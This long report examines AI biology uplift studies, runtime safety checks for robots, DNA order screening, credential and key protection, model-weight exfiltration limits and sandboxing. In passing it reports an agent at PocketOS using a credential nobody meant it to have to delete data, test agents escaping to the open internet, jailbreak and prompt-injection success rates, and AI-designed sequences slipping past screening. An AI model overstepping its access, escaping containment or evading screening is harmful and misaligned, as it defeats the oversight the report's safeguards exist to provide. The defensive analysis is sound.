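Both laboratory studies found far less benefit from AI than novices get on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

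The published uplift of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two accuracies, about 3.4, is fairer to compare with Active Site's 1.4, which is a ratio of success rates. The difference is still large, and the age of the models can't explain it, because participants in both studies used models of much the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

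A more likely explanation is that a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the work after the model gives a correct answer, whereas a written test ends with the answer. A novice who receives a wrong answer also may not find out until days later, when the cells die or the DNA turns out to be faulty.

Novices can also leave nearly all of a computer-based task to the model, whereas a chatbot can't do their pipetting in a laboratory. Leaving the computer-based tasks to the model would often have improved the results, because models working alone frequently scored higher than the novices they were assisting.

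The control groups also differ. Zhang and colleagues chose questions that are hard to look up, and people with only the internet got nearly all of them wrong, whereas basic laboratory technique is easy to look up. For one long virology problem in their study, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start. The AI group scored 0.53 and the internet group 0.58, a difference that could easily be chance. AI seemed to add nothing once people had the right document, but this is weak evidence because the models did not receive the paper and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions.

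British government research shows a similar benefit for planning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The institute also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and the UK government said this work would previously have been out of their reach. That statement calls for care, because success with a model counts as uplift only to the extent that similar people fail without one. In the Active Site trial, most people succeeded at cell culture in both the AI group and the group without AI.

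### The wrong people, using old models badly

Trained biologists may gain more from AI than novices do. They can recognise a wrong answer and ask a sharper question, and they may need help with only one part of a procedure. Trained scientists also ran the weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, which is a reason to look beyond beginners if the concern is deliberate misuse. The case for studying novices is that there are far more of them, so even a small improvement in their chances could matter.

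No laboratory trial of uplift among trained biologists seems to exist. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expects such studies to be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the task is new research rather than an established procedure.

The same essay acknowledges that a trial measures the model together with its user, and so may underestimate what a more skilled user could get from it. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that better use wouldn't have helped, since people who were struggling may have asked more questions, though it does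 suggest that telling everyone to use the chatbot more would not have changed the result. The AI users considered the models less helpful by the eighth week than they had in the second.

The most serious objection is that the models in the trial are now old. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and more than a year of development has followed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that derailed the cloning task and handle badly written questions better.

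If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task. That is 32% of the AI group, double the actual 16%. This rough estimate is generous because it assumes that the people with bad plans were as capable at lab work as those with good ones. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest flagship model as highly capable at biology, but not distinctly better than its recent predecessors. OpenAI also had the firm Sequitur Research test whether the model could run several weeks of laboratory work by itself, including recovering from mistakes. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the laboratory was simulated, and the company has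 not yet decided what result would be worrying.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Active Site comparison with 2026 models, so we don't know whether the gap between on-screen and bench performance has narrowed. I expect it has for planning, where the models themselves made the errors, but there is much less evidence either way about manual work. The original cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, which is affordable by the industry's standards. The METR essay proposes running such trials every six months.

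### Working around the missing skill

Besides giving better advice, a system can help unskilled people by watching them work. LabOS, which is built around smart goggles, guides people through a procedure as they carry it out. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that junior scientists with a week of LabOS training matched experts on one procedure, which raised the amount of a particular protein in cells. Cong, one of the developers, said he couldn't tell the two groups' results apart. Junior scientists know much more than Active Site's undergraduates did, and one procedure is a narrow test, but the goggles address the kind of skill that is hardest to convey in text.

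An automated laboratory can also let people run experiments without the manual skill that the Active Site participants spent eight weeks trying to acquire. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. In demonstrations, the agents improved a method of making DNA. They also stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

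Automated laboratories still need other people with hands-on skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that humans built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked it, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, so there were no living cells to keep healthy. The title of Sisson's (2026) article, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, roughly describes the division of labour at other automated laboratories.

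Automation of this kind shifts the need for tacit knowledge from the user to the people who build and maintain the laboratory. The obstacle for an unskilled person is then access to such a laboratory, which its operators can refuse.

It also leaves the judgement about what to do next, which Jia and colleagues rank among the slower skills to learn. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that real laboratory work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests built from the tidy figures in published papers may miss these problems. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to choose the next step. The best two agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria drawn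 from the laboratories' own decisions.

Each agent tried each task only once, and a laboratory's own decision isn't always the best one. The agents were generally good at interpreting the earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. Without the hint, they had trouble recognising which part of that knowledge they needed for the next experiment.

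## Physical limits on robots and other machines

When an agent in an automated laboratory chooses the wrong experiment, the instruments run it. If the equipment includes a mobile robot, a wrong command can also injure somebody. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the term "physical AI" for systems that "perceive, model, and act upon the physical world through continuous feedback". Such a robot senses, moves and senses again many times a second, so engineers can limit it before and during a movement.

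### From the command to the wheels

Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying batch 12, and the model commands it to drive to the waste room at 1.5 metres a second. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of research on authorising machine actions, sets out four conditions to check before a machine moves. The system's picture of its surroundings must be reliable, the action must be physically feasible, the action must obey the rules of the task and the site, and somebody must be able to reconstruct the decision later. The model's command is only a proposal until it passes these checks. The model's confidence can't replace them, because it can be highly confident in a command based on a false picture of the corridor.

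The sensed state comes first because the later checks rely on it. If a stack of boxes hides part of the corridor, the robot's map may show free space where a person is standing. The route then looks feasible and permitted, and the robot sets off. Because no program crashes and no alarm sounds, Or calls this a silent failure.

The feasibility check includes whether the robot can stop in time. If v is its speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration, then:

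stopping distance = vt + v²/2a

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 3 m/s², travels 0.30 metres before the brakes act and 0.375 metres while they do, so it needs 0.675 metres to stop. If its sensor reads 0.8 metres of clear floor but could be wrong by 0.15 metres, the robot can count on only 0.65 metres and shouldn't proceed at that speed.

Doubling the robot's speed from 1.5 to 3 m/s more than triples its stopping distance, to 2.1 metres. Even at the lower speed, a robot that had to wait two seconds for a large language model to detect an obstacle would travel 3 metres before it began to brake. A fast local controller therefore has to handle the braking, whatever model plans the route.

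When a command fails a check, the checking system can modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or refer it to a person. In Or's warehouse example, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin, but an obstructed view leaves only 0.8 metres that it can rely on. Slowing to 1 m/s would cut the distance needed to about 0.76 metres, so the robot could continue.

The check against task rules covers whether the robot may enter this corridor with this load and whether disposal needs a signature, much as a digital action might need approval. Checks on the robot's surroundings must continue while it moves, because somebody may step out of a doorway. The fallback depends on the machine, since a wheeled robot can usually stop but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. Investigators can use a record of the command, the sensor readings, the rules in force and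 the decision to work out which check failed.

### A test of runtime checks

Or's review describes these checks without testing them. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, built a similar system and tested it in simulation, using a robot arm on a mobile base. Their agent can't command the motors directly and instead requests a packaged skill, such as grasping. Each skill specifies the permissions it needs, its risk level and whether the robot can undo the action.

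A separate software layer then admits or rejects the request and checks it against the rules for the current setting, and may reduce the speed or force. While the robot moves, a monitoring program checks for violations, and a recovery program can retry, back away or hand control to a person. The researchers ran 1,000 randomised trials of each method. Half the trials included an unauthorised request, and others included problems during movement, such as excessive force or a person coming too close.

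| Result | No checks | Fixed rules before movement | Two-stage filter before movement | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions intercepted | 0% | 59.5% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during movement | 0% | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Violations after which the robot continued unsafely | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries from failure | 33.4% | 46.0% | 38.3% | 90.7% |

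By design, filtering requests in advance works equally well with or without the rest of the system, but it does nothing about a hazard that appears later. The 61.3% detection rate also largely reflects the design, because the researchers set the monitor's probability of detecting a violation at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in four settings, an average of 0.6. When they raised it to 1 in every setting, detection rose to 96.4%. The results show what a monitor of a given quality would contribute, but not how good a monitor on a real robot would be. The published comparison of sensitivities also leaves out false alarms, so maximum sensitivity appears to have no drawback.

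The system detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close. It responds to people only in the setting labelled as shared with humans, and not in the other three, which include the one for a real robot in a restricted area. Qin and colleagues consider this a matter of calibration. The default is still worrying, because nobody has planned for a person who wanders into an area that should be empty.

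The researchers also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing the checks, assuming that the robot accepts commands only through the checking layer. The proof would not cover an agent with a second route to the motors. An agent might find such a route in the same way that the coding agent at PocketOS found a credential that nobody had meant it to use.

If the checking layer crashes, the system halts the robot by default. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause trouble in an operation where timing matters. They also recommend against putting their layer inside control loops that run faster than once a millisecond, where they prefer safeguards in the controller or the hardware.

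### Limits outside the model

A motor controller can enforce a speed cap on every command, whatever its source. Safety standards for industrial robots, for example, limit an arm to 0.25 m/s while a person within its reach programs it by hand. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a machine at that speed stops in about 6 centimetres. It also has one thirty-sixth of the kinetic energy it would have at 1.5 m/s, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A force cap works similarly, by limiting the motors' torque or stopping the arm when it meets too much resistance.

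A hard-wired interlock physically prevents an action unless a condition is met. For example, opening the gate of a robot's cage can break the circuit that powers the robot's motors. If the circuit contains no software, no command from a model can keep the power on.

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software for protection that hardware interlocks had provided in an earlier model, the Therac-20. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Investigators later found one of its software errors in the Therac-20 too, where the interlocks had prevented the error from hurting anyone.

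An emergency stop button cuts the power, either immediately or after braking the machine. Somebody has to notice the danger and press it. If that takes one second, the robot in the corridor travels another 1.5 metres, which brings its total stopping distance to nearly 2.2 metres. The person may press the button too late to prevent the first collision but can still prevent a second.

Training a model to refuse dangerous orders is less dependable than a cap on torque, which is the same for every prompt, because an attacker can try to persuade the model to comply. Or cites experiments in which attackers got robots controlled by language models to take harmful physical actions. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the attacks in a new test of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones, up from 82% for an earlier model, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026),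 a Chinese news report. But one attack in 200 still worked, and an attacker can usually try again.

A large gap in physical limits is that they don't prevent wrong actions that stay within them. A robot can discard batch 11 instead of batch 12 without exceeding any cap on speed or force. People also defeat interlocks, for instance by taping down the switch on a gate that keeps interrupting their work.

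### Protection layers

Industrial plants rarely depend on a single safeguard. Suppose a fault in a chemical plant lets the pressure in a tank rise dangerously once every ten years. An alarm should prompt an operator to act, but this fails 1 time in 10. An automatic shutdown system should then stop the process, and it fails 1 time in 100. The expected number of accidents per year is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

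That is one accident in 10,000 years. Engineers call the alarm and the shutdown system independent protection layers. Multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the shutdown system is no more likely to fail when the alarm has failed.

If both layers use the same network connection, and a connection problem disables both in 1 fault out of 100, the chance that neither layer works rises from 0.001 to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. Accidents would then happen about every 910 years on average, 11 times as often as before. Making the shutdown system ten times more reliable would lengthen this only to about 990 years, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared connection.

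An AI agent that can change both the alarm settings and the shutdown system creates the same problem, and may also cause the original fault. For example, an agent with no bad intent might wrongly conclude that a pressure sensor is broken and, because of that one mistake, raise the pressure, silence the alarm and override the shutdown. If every fault happened this way, the two layers would prevent nothing and the plant would have an accident every ten years.

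Even when the layers stay independent, an agent can increase how often the plant needs them. If its mistakes cause the fault ten times a year instead of once in ten years, the same two layers allow an accident every century.

Human attackers have already reached a safety layer through a network. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant installed malicious software on the controllers of its emergency shutdown system. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allows changes. The intrusion was discovered after it accidentally triggered a shutdown.

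A mechanical relief valve avoids this route because the pressure in the tank opens it, with no need for a network. Connecting safety equipment to a network lets engineers spot a faulty part without waiting for the next inspection. A one-way link, which carries readings out but no commands in, keeps most of that benefit.

### What robots can do

These limits matter more as models get better at controlling machines, which they have done very quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. The results depended heavily on how the researchers connected the model to the robot.

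*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practised each task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, including all 40 that involved walking to a goal, playing a toy piano, using an abacus or fitting a part on a conveyor. Across all models, nearly every attempt to load a dishwasher failed, and no model got a single item of laundry into a washing machine.

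Ten successes in ten trials can't rule out a substantial failure rate. A robot that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten trials, if the trials are independent.

AI models are also getting better at controlling physical robots. The robotics company XDOF had models control a two-armed robot through 16 tasks, 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate as 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which AI models had failed to do in all 143 previous valid attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks. In August 2026, the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 25% of the tasks. By November that share had reached 43%, although it had grown by only eight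 percentage points over the whole previous year. Robots are still slow, and most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

The highest success rate, 96%, comes from a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. The robot used Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced in November, while a second Gemini model kept track of the overall job. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into robot movements. As 凤凰网科技 notes, the company did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line.

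If the 96% success rate applies to each bracket, a robot that picks one a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a failure. A worker may need only a few seconds to fix a misplaced bracket, if somebody notices it before it reaches a car.

### The operating domain

A success rate is an average over the situations in the test. Engineers call the conditions a machine is designed and tested for its "operating domain", which includes the task, the place, the load and the people nearby. The factory result covers brackets on particular production lines, and it followed preparation for the job. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that the chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said a few weeks of further training had markedly improved the model's performance, and that performance fell only slightly when the robot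 moved to the real line.

The same model did less well at some other jobs, by amounts no one could have predicted from its 96% success rate. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time.

General-purpose models can adapt, so a good result in one setting is some evidence of how they will perform in another. The Artificial Analysis test changed the room, lighting and layout between practice and evaluation, and the models still succeeded often. But they were repeating a task they had practised, and the wide differences between tasks suggest that skill at one carries over unevenly to the next.

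Leaving the domain can also invalidate the physical checks. If a heavier load halves the corridor robot's braking deceleration to 1.5 m/s², its stopping distance at 1.5 m/s rises from 0.675 to 1.05 metres. A checking system that still used the old distance could approve a movement that ends in a collision, even if the model was driving as well as before.

A machine can enforce some limits on its use itself, with a weight sensor that prevents it from moving when overloaded or a boundary that it can't cross. Written instructions are weaker. Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering function of its Autopilot system, only on limited-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In 2023 the company recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because, as Or recounts, Autopilot's controls didn't do enough to prevent misuse.

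## Custody of materials, credentials and model weights

Tesla's instructions were easy to ignore partly because the drivers already had the cars. Custody, the actual possession of something an action needs, limits people differently from how rules or ignorance do. Suppose a visiting scientist knows how to thaw batch 12 and the firm has no objection. The scientist still can't thaw it if a colleague has locked the freezer and taken the key home, even with a perfect explanation of thawing from an AI model.

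The protection custody gives depends on how easily a thief can copy what is being held. A thief can make a perfect copy of a password or a file of model weights, but can't copy a kilogram of metal. Living material is in between, because a small stolen sample can grow into a large one.

### Fissile and biological material

Custody works best as a limit on nuclear weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes industrial plants that few governments have. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats about 8 kg of plutonium as the point at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Plant operators weigh and record their material, and inspectors check the records against the material on site.

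Measurement error leaves gaps in this accounting. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, it could lose track of 80 kg, ten times the agency's figure of 8 kg. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can reveal a removal without anyone weighing the material.

Little of this carries over to biology. Some dangerous microbes live in soil or animals, and laboratories and hospitals keep others for ordinary work. Weighing a sample is of little use because one cell can become about a million after twenty doublings. A vial also gives off no radiation for port detectors to pick up. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) reports that US border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it.

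Since smallpox was eradicated, only two laboratories have officially held the virus. But a virus's genetic sequence is information, and companies that make DNA to order can turn it into physical material.

### How screening of DNA orders works

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a supplier, which makes and ships the molecule. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call this step the natural place for a safeguard, because every digital design must become a physical molecule before it can affect a living system.

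Suppliers screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the order, and ideally the proteins it would produce, with a database of "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Vaccine researchers order such sequences too, so a match does not establish intent. The supplier therefore also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use before filling, refusing or reporting the order. A Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security guide (2025) to an earlier US framework also lists duties to keep records and protect the supplier's own computers.

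Screening software is weakest against sequences that don't resemble anything in its database. In an experiment described by Chan and colleagues, Wittmann and colleagues used AI protein-design tools to produce variants of hazardous proteins, and existing screening often missed them. The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised software detected far more of the variants. On ABC-Bench, a set of biology tests for AI agents, every agent tested beat the median human expert on tasks that included evading screening. Someone who gets a sequence past screening still has much to do before producing a working pathogen, but suppliers need to keep improving their software.

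Each supplier also sees only the orders it receives. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which hazardous sequences escaped the checks when split among several orders, and they recommend that suppliers share information. Customers may object to competitors seeing their designs. A system called SecureDNA partly addresses this objection by checking a sequence against a hazard database without revealing the sequence to the database's operator or the database to whoever submits the sequence.

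The biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those catch a given order, a buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid screening by ordering from one of them, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep that information hard to find.

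Reporting matters as much as refusal. In three independent random attempts, the chance that at least one supplier fills the order is about 63%, and the chance that at least one flags it is about 98%. A refused buyer can keep trying, but the authorities will almost always have a lead if suppliers also report the order.

### The rules in December 2026

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a 2023 executive order that made screening a condition of federal funding. Another executive order reversed this in 2025. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening.

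NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that will require anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who is buying, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

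These purchasing rules are not yet binding. The policy takes effect in phases, with full effect in October 2027. On 30 November, CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* was still advising institutions to prepare for the deadlines. For now, most screening in the United States depends on suppliers choosing to do it and customers insisting on it. California is a partial exception because it has a state law and purchasing guidance for its public universities. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key policies* compares these with the earlier federal framework.

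Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a legal requirement. The European Commission has proposed screening and reporting duties that, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, would extend to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. That proposal is not law, and Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers first debated it only in June 2026. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market.

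Even when fully in force, the American policy won't cover laboratories that take no federal money. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that firms that screen have had to compete with those that don't. This helps explain why DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in signing an open letter for mandatory screening, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend the screening requirement to the whole market.

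Biosecurity experts see further gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the risk from fragments shorter than the 50-nucleotide cut-off. Monrad and colleagues agree that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, because methods of assembling DNA have advanced.

The policy requires new benchtop synthesisers to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that machines already in laboratories are exempt, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Screening therefore controls one route to a dangerous material. Sentinel Bio has started a second programme on some of the other routes, including live pathogens, contract research firms and automated laboratories.

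### Credentials, signing keys and payment rights

Computer systems represent authority as credentials that a person or program can hold, such as the token that the PocketOS agent found. Engineers can make these credentials expire sooner, make them harder to copy, or require further proof of authorization alongside them.

A short-lived token might expire after 15 minutes, so an agent that finds one in a file the next day can't use it. Such an expiry would have prevented the PocketOS deletion if the token had already been in the file for longer than that. It would not have stopped an agent with a fresh token, because the deletion took only nine seconds. Restricting a token's permissions limits what its holder can do before it expires.

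A system that issues new tokens usually does so with a signing key, a secret number that produces signatures other computers can check. Anyone who steals the key can make new tokens at will. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024) found that intruders had done this with a Microsoft key from 2016 that still worked in 2023, and had read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations.

Engineers can make a key harder to steal by generating it inside a chip that signs on request but never releases the key. A thief who copies every file on the computer can't sign with that key, but an intruder who controls the computer can request signatures from the chip for as long as the connection lasts. Some devices therefore require a person to touch them before each signature, which software running on the computer can't do.

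A two-person rule requires two key holders to approve an action, so one thief, one dishonest employee or one mistake isn't enough to trigger it. If each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that both are stolen is 0.01%. The rule can also cause delays, because if each holder is independently available 90% of the time, both are available only 81% of the time. Requiring any two of three holders raises availability to about 97%, but it also raises the chance that two keys are stolen to 0.03%, a risk many organisations would accept.

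These figures hold only if failures are independent, as with the failure rates of protection layers in a chemical plant. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, where several people had to approve each transfer with their own keys. The thieves tampered with the software that displayed the transfer and didn't steal any keys. The signers approved a different transaction from the one on their screens.

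Spending is easier to limit because it can be capped at a set amount. An agent with a $200 prepaid card can waste or misuse at most $200, while an agent with the company's main card can spend up to the bank's limit, including by hiring people to do physical work.

### How long it takes to copy a model

While a developer keeps a model's weights on its own computers, it can monitor how people use the model, close accounts and withdraw the model. These controls don't apply to a stolen copy run on other hardware. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory for its weights. Eight Nvidia H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes in total, and a company or government could easily obtain them.

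Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key. But the computers that run the model have to decrypt the weights, so an intruder on those machines may be able to read them. The key also has to be guarded, and at perhaps 256 bits it is so much smaller than the weights that it could be sent out over almost any connection in an instant. Keeping the key in hardware and releasing the weights only to approved machines addresses this. Limiting access also helps, since every person or program that can read the weights gives a thief another way to get them.

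The size of the file gives the defender one advantage. An egress control restricts what data may leave an environment, where it may go and how fast. If a control caps the rate of outgoing data, then:

time to copy = (parameters × bytes per parameter × 8) / bits per second

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, total 8 trillion bits. Transferring them out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

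| Route out | Time for one full copy |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 1 megabit per second, weights reduced to half a byte each | 46 days |
| Ten separate connections at 1 megabit per second each | 9.3 days |
| Portable drive writing 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes |

The calculation assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance without a break, compresses nothing beyond what the table states, loses no capacity to transmission overhead, and goes unnoticed. A cap alone doesn't stop the theft. It gives the defender 93 days to detect it, which helps little if nobody examines the traffic. As the last row shows, a network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the data out on a drive.

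A tight cap is practical for a store of weights that few people need to reach, but much harder to apply to the machines that answer customers. At 50 tokens (word fragments) a second and about four bytes per token, each customer uses 1,600 bits per second, so a cap of 1 megabit per second would allow only about 625 customers at once. A million simultaneous customers need 1.6 gigabits per second. If 1% of that traffic were stolen weights, a full copy would leave in under six days. Developers therefore have to check the content of outgoing traffic as well as its volume.

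### What the laboratories report

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable cyber organisations, mainly those of states, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations.

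Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had introduced an early form of egress cap and required two people to authorise access to weights. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced tighter measures after tests of the model that became GPT-6 Astra. These measures included restricted network access and stronger protection and encryption of weights. OpenAI also paused whatever internal work on the model did not yet meet the new requirements. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training.

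Neither OpenAI statement gives a RAND level, a cap on outgoing data or the result of an attempted theft. A company has good reasons to keep some details from attackers, but it could name its target level without revealing much. Without a stated level, outsiders can tell that security has become stricter but not which attackers it would stop. The RAND levels were also written when the likely thieves were people. Since OpenAI's test agents broke out to the open internet in July 2026, developers have also had to consider theft by agents running on their own machines.

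### Published weights

Some developers deliberately give up custody of their model weights. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and made its weights public on 4 November. During those 12 days, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. Now anyone can keep a copy, and Moonshot can't monitor how people use it, cut off an abusive user or make anybody install a corrected version. A licence can forbid misuse, but it can't stop someone who already has the weights.

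Chan and colleagues argue that every safeguard they discuss becomes unenforceable once a developer releases the weights. But changes to the weights themselves remain in each copy, at least until somebody alters them. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot relied on such a change when it removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

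The model's failure rate on that test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But its predecessor had failed 67% of the time, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Much of a model's hacking ability is probably general skill with software, which Moonshot couldn't remove without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

Further training can also give a model abilities that its developer tried to exclude. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained the open model on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Chan and colleagues also describe a way to alter weights that makes such retraining less effective, though informed attackers still recovered some of the restricted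 abilities.

Publishing a model's weights lets researchers examine it directly and lets a hospital run it without sending patients' records to another company. But Chan and colleagues object that developers of biological tools often publish by default, without assessing the risk. They cite a survey in which 61.5% of the tools rated as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Someone who downloads such a tool still has to obtain the DNA, and a supplier can refuse to make it.

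## Sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits

Even if a developer keeps its model weights secure, a running agent can affect whatever its computer can reach. To limit that reach, developers usually start with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a system's code runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents this way. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that when a model calls a tool, such as a program that executes code, the testing software performs the action inside the sandbox. The model itself can run on a different machine.

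Training a model to refuse harmful instructions makes it less likely to follow them, but does not limit which systems and data it can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, reports success rates for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. If a sandbox contains no credentials, attackers cannot steal any from it, however many times they try.

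### How each boundary works

To open a file or contact another computer, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk, memory and network. A process sandbox is a set of rules that the kernel applies to one program's requests. If an AI agent may write only to its own results folder, the kernel refuses any attempt to change payroll records, whether the attempt came from a mistake, an attack or a clever plan.

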